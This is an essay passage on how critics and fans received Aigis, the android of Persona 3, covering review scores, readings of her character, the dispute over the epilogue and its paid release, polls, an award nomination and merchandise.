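Review scores are a poor guide to what critics thought of Aigis, because each one covers a whole game. On Metacritic, the original Persona 3 has 86 out of 100, and FES and Portable both have 89. Critics liked the school life and the friendships, but some found the fighting repetitive. The epilogue in FES keeps the fighting and drops the school life. Shane Bettenhausen of 1UP thought it gave the story closure it needed, while Kevin VanOrd of GameSpot found it less interesting without the social side. Neither comment is good evidence of what they thought of Aigis, although she is the epilogue's lead.

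DeAngelus (2008) called Aigis a fan favorite in *PS2 Preview* on 19 March, a month before FES reached North America. English-speaking players who had not imported FES knew only the first version, which has neither her Social Link nor the epilogue. A preview is weak evidence of what fans think, but if DeAngelus was right, Aigis became popular through the main plot alone.

Thomas reviewed FES for RPGFan in *Shin Megami Tensei* and gave it 98 out of 100 overall and 96 for story. But one of Thomas's two questions for owners of the original was whether they had enjoyed the combat enough to play a whole epilogue of it.

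### What critics said about her character

Kotaku's ranking of the Reload cast puts Aigis third of nine, behind Junpei and Akihiko, and calls her the heart of Persona 3. It argues that society has not molded her as it molds most people, so once she drops other people's expectations she can work out what is important to her. This argument is unusual in treating her origins as an advantage, but it is hard to accept as it stands, because the Kirijo Group molded her far more deliberately than any society molds a teenager. Kotaku evidently doesn't think the theme belongs to Aigis alone, since it ranks Junpei first for a related reason. He learns that caring about someone makes life worth living even though it gives him something to lose.

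Gibbs, in *Every Persona 3 Reload Social Link*, ranks Aigis's link first. Gibbs reads it as a discussion of death in which Aigis at first thinks that, as a machine, she needn't worry about dying as others do, but reconsiders because she has come so close to it. Gibbs also loved the slow change in how she talks, which a guide to the best answers can't capture. The complaint is that the link comes so late that it is easy to miss, because players are also trying to finish other links and prepare for the last battle. Good writing doesn't remove the objection that Aigis can never turn the player down, but it helps explain why players who object might still like the link.

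The Spectator's *Forget Persona 5, Persona 3 Reload is the best Persona game* (2025), an opinion piece by a player, identifies a problem, such as grief or immaturity, for each of Yukari, Junpei, Mitsuru and Akihiko. It then describes Aigis separately, as a robot who evolves.

The 2024 epilogue, Episode Aigis, prompted more writing about her but received a lower average score. OpenCritic, which collects reviews, gives it 76, and only 39% of critics recommend it. Push Square gave it 6 out of 10, IGN 8 and The Games Machine 9. Individual reviews, such as those by Game8, Joshua, Czerwinski (2024) and God is a Geek, show the reasons more clearly.

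| Review | Score | Story and characters | Play and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game8 | 96/100 | Full marks for story; Aigis comes into her own | Still repetitive; worth $35 |
| Joshua | 8/10 | Yukari and Junpei stand out; superb ending; Aigis's silences jar | Much better dungeons; poor pacing; expensive |
| Czerwinski | 8 | Keeps the appeal of the main game | Metis is useful in battle; stuttering in the shopping mall; worth $35 |
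| God is a Geek | 7.5/10 | Intriguing story | Wonderful combat; no social side; characters need leveling up again |

Nearly all the complaints are in the last column. The exception is Joshua's complaint about the scenes in which Aigis stops speaking, which he did not consider a major fault. The average of 76 mostly reflects opinions of the thirty hours of dungeons.

Game8 found it ironic that an android stirs such raw emotion. Amanda Tan, who reviewed the expansion for ONE Esports, also saw irony in a game that explores a human theme like grief from an android's point of view. The irony depends on assuming that machines don't grieve, which the story has already contradicted over months of in-game time.

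Tan reviewed Reload as a newcomer to Persona who had avoided learning how the game ended. Players routinely fuse old Personas into new ones, but Tan did not plan to fuse Orpheus, the only tangible thing left of the protagonist after his death. Aigis holds on to what he left behind in much the same way.

Very few critics have written about Aigis as a portrayal of AI or compared her with present-day systems, and there is no evidence that she has influenced public debate about those systems.

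### The quarrel over the epilogue

Many players thought the story was already finished. Kotaku's review of the remade epilogue calls the original ending a perfect expression of the game's whole message and concedes a compelling case against adding to it. Before FES, players posted theories in forum threads about what had happened on the roof. The Answer settled the question, and according to Game8, many fans found the result disheartening.

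Critics disagree about what the epilogue spoiled because they read the original ending differently. Automaton describes the protagonist lying down for a well-earned rest while his friends celebrate, so it sees the epilogue as breaking the illusion of a happy ending. Kotaku describes him falling into a sleep from which he will never wake while his friends arrive full of joy. Players who thought he survived learn from the epilogue that he died. If they already thought he was dying, they lose only some ambiguity and may well wonder what his friends did next.

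The main game's message is that friendship gives life meaning even though everyone dies. Kotaku defends the epilogue, The Answer, by arguing that it has to show this message holding up after an actual death. Kotaku also disagrees that the friends should have learned to cope by then. They had already lost Shinjiro, a teammate who died in the autumn, but losing one friend doesn't prepare people to lose another. This is a good argument for having an epilogue, but not necessarily for one with so many dungeons.

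Yukari also faced considerable backlash from fans, according to Game8, and some felt the epilogue had undermined her. She spends much of the main story learning to trust people, but in the epilogue she is irritable and cold, above all toward Aigis. She acts this way because she loved the protagonist, but Aigis was the one who was with him when he died and who inherited his power.

Joshua thinks the change in her makes complete sense and calls the story's handling of it a favorite part of the expansion. Tan felt no attachment to Yukari in the main game but ended up sympathizing with her more than with anyone else. Game8 argues that her flaws make her more human.

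Yukari's defenders are right that a grieving person can be unfair, and that a character doesn't have to be pleasant to be well written. But the writers made it harder to sympathize with her by taking her love for the protagonist for granted in the epilogue. In the main game, she falls in love only if the player makes the right choices. Players who spent the year with somebody else may see a classmate behaving like a widow, so it's not surprising that some of them lost patience with her.

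Yukari is jealous of Aigis and resents her as a rival who got something Yukari wanted, so she is treating Aigis as a person rather than a piece of equipment.

Some of the old hostility to The Answer was probably about the fighting. Sportskeeda's reviewer had mixed feelings about the original version and remembers that many people loved it and many did not. RPGFan's reviewer came to the remake with negative memories of the original. Game8 recalls that FES players were stuck on the hard setting in the epilogue. The remake lets them choose. The plot is the same, yet an RPG Site writer said the remake had finally made them appreciate The Answer. They had found Reload too easy and welcomed a harder epilogue. Joshua, who hadn't much enjoyed the original, found the new dungeons faster and less of a chore.

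We can't tell from these accounts how many players are on each side. They are critics' recollections of other fans, and the people who reviewed the epilogue in 2024 likely wanted one.

### Selling the epilogue separately

Atlus sold the remade epilogue as part of a $34.99 expansion pass. PC Gamer's *'We were in such dire need of talent'* reported that Atlus would not sell the pass's contents separately, so anyone who wanted the end of the story also had to buy costumes and background music from other Persona games. A few months earlier, Wada had assured fans that Reload was "a complete experience".

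Before the expansion came out, Automaton found that many fans saw it as a cash grab. GamingTrend's reviewer had friends who refused to buy Reload until they knew whether Atlus would put the epilogue into a new version two years later.

Wada said the producers abandoned the epilogue because Takuya Yamaguchi's team was working solely on the main story and had almost nobody to spare. Wada considered directing it himself. Then another team at Atlus offered Yu Hashizume, who had worked on Soul Hackers 2. Taking him on was an exception to normal practice. In Digital Trends' *Atlus almost ‘gave up’ on making Persona 3 Reload’s The Answer DLC*, Wada added that fan requests after Reload's announcement were the deciding factor in making the epilogue.

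According to PC Gamer's headline, Atlus removed the epilogue from the main game, but by Wada's account no finished epilogue existed to remove. That reasonably explains why it came late, but it doesn't explain the bundle. It also fits poorly with the earlier promise, since Wada told Digital Trends that he had considered the epilogue essential from the start because it completes the story. Digital Trends also reports that serious work on it began before Reload went on sale.

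Kotaku still preferred this arrangement to Atlus's approach to Persona 4 and Persona 5, which required fans to buy and replay an entire expanded game to see the new material. Czerwinski and Game8 both thought the expansion was worth the money. Gamer Matters called it the perfect icing on the remake but advised readers to wait for a sale, and Joshua suggested that people who only wanted the story watch someone else play it.

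The argument was about Atlus rather than Aigis, even though the product was named after her. Still, players who stopped at the end of Reload didn't see her grieve, so they got to know her less well.

### Polls and forums

A poll of the Persona games is better documented than polls of their characters. GoNintendo's *Persona 3 voted #1 Persona game in Japanese poll* reports a survey by Japan's Netorabo Survey Team, which received 1,341 responses. Persona 3 came first with 428 votes, just ahead of Persona 5 with 401, and Persona 4 had 304. These votes don't separate Aigis's popularity from that of the rest of the cast. The survey also counted the original, FES and Portable together, so it doesn't show whether players preferred the versions with more of Aigis in them.

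Forum posts can show why players like Aigis. In Phansite's *Who's your favorite character in all of Persona?*, an archived discussion, one player can't decide between Junpei and Aigis. Another prefers Yusuke, an artist from Persona 5, overall, but picks Aigis as the best character in Persona 3 because she is kind and protective. This player doesn't mention that she is a machine. A couple of posts can't represent players in general, but they show that someone can love the character without having any view about androids.

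### An award nomination and a racing car

Dawn M. Bennett's performance in Reload earned a nomination for Best Supporting Performer at the 2024 Golden Joystick Awards. Games Press' *Winners Announced at the 42nd Golden Joystick Awards* lists six nominations in the category, which Briana White won for playing Aerith in Final Fantasy VII Rebirth. The public chose the winner, and Rebirth was very popular, also winning awards for its lead performer, storytelling and soundtrack.

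Bennett's nomination was the only one Persona 3 Reload received in any category. The game was not nominated for storytelling, nor was its epilogue nominated as an expansion. The nomination is therefore good evidence that her performance stood out, but it is not an endorsement of the writing. It has some bearing on Aigis as a character, because much of the change in Aigis comes through in her voice.

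Merchandise shows only that companies expect people to recognize Aigis. In June 2024, the publisher G-Mode rereleased the mobile prequel *Aegis: The First Mission* for Nintendo Switch and Windows, after years when nobody could buy it. Stenbuck (2026) reported in *Persona 3 Reload Hero and Aigis Look Up Figures Show Up* that the toy company Megahouse would release palm-sized vinyl figures of Aigis and the protagonist in late February 2027, at ¥4,950 each.

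Sega also announced Aigis as a free addition to Sonic Racing: CrossWorlds, in a season due to start on 3 November 2026. Joker, the hero of Persona 5, was already in the game. Her car, the Palladion Dressy, is named after her first Persona, according to *Aigis from Persona 3 Reload Coming to Sonic Racing* (Alex, 2026).
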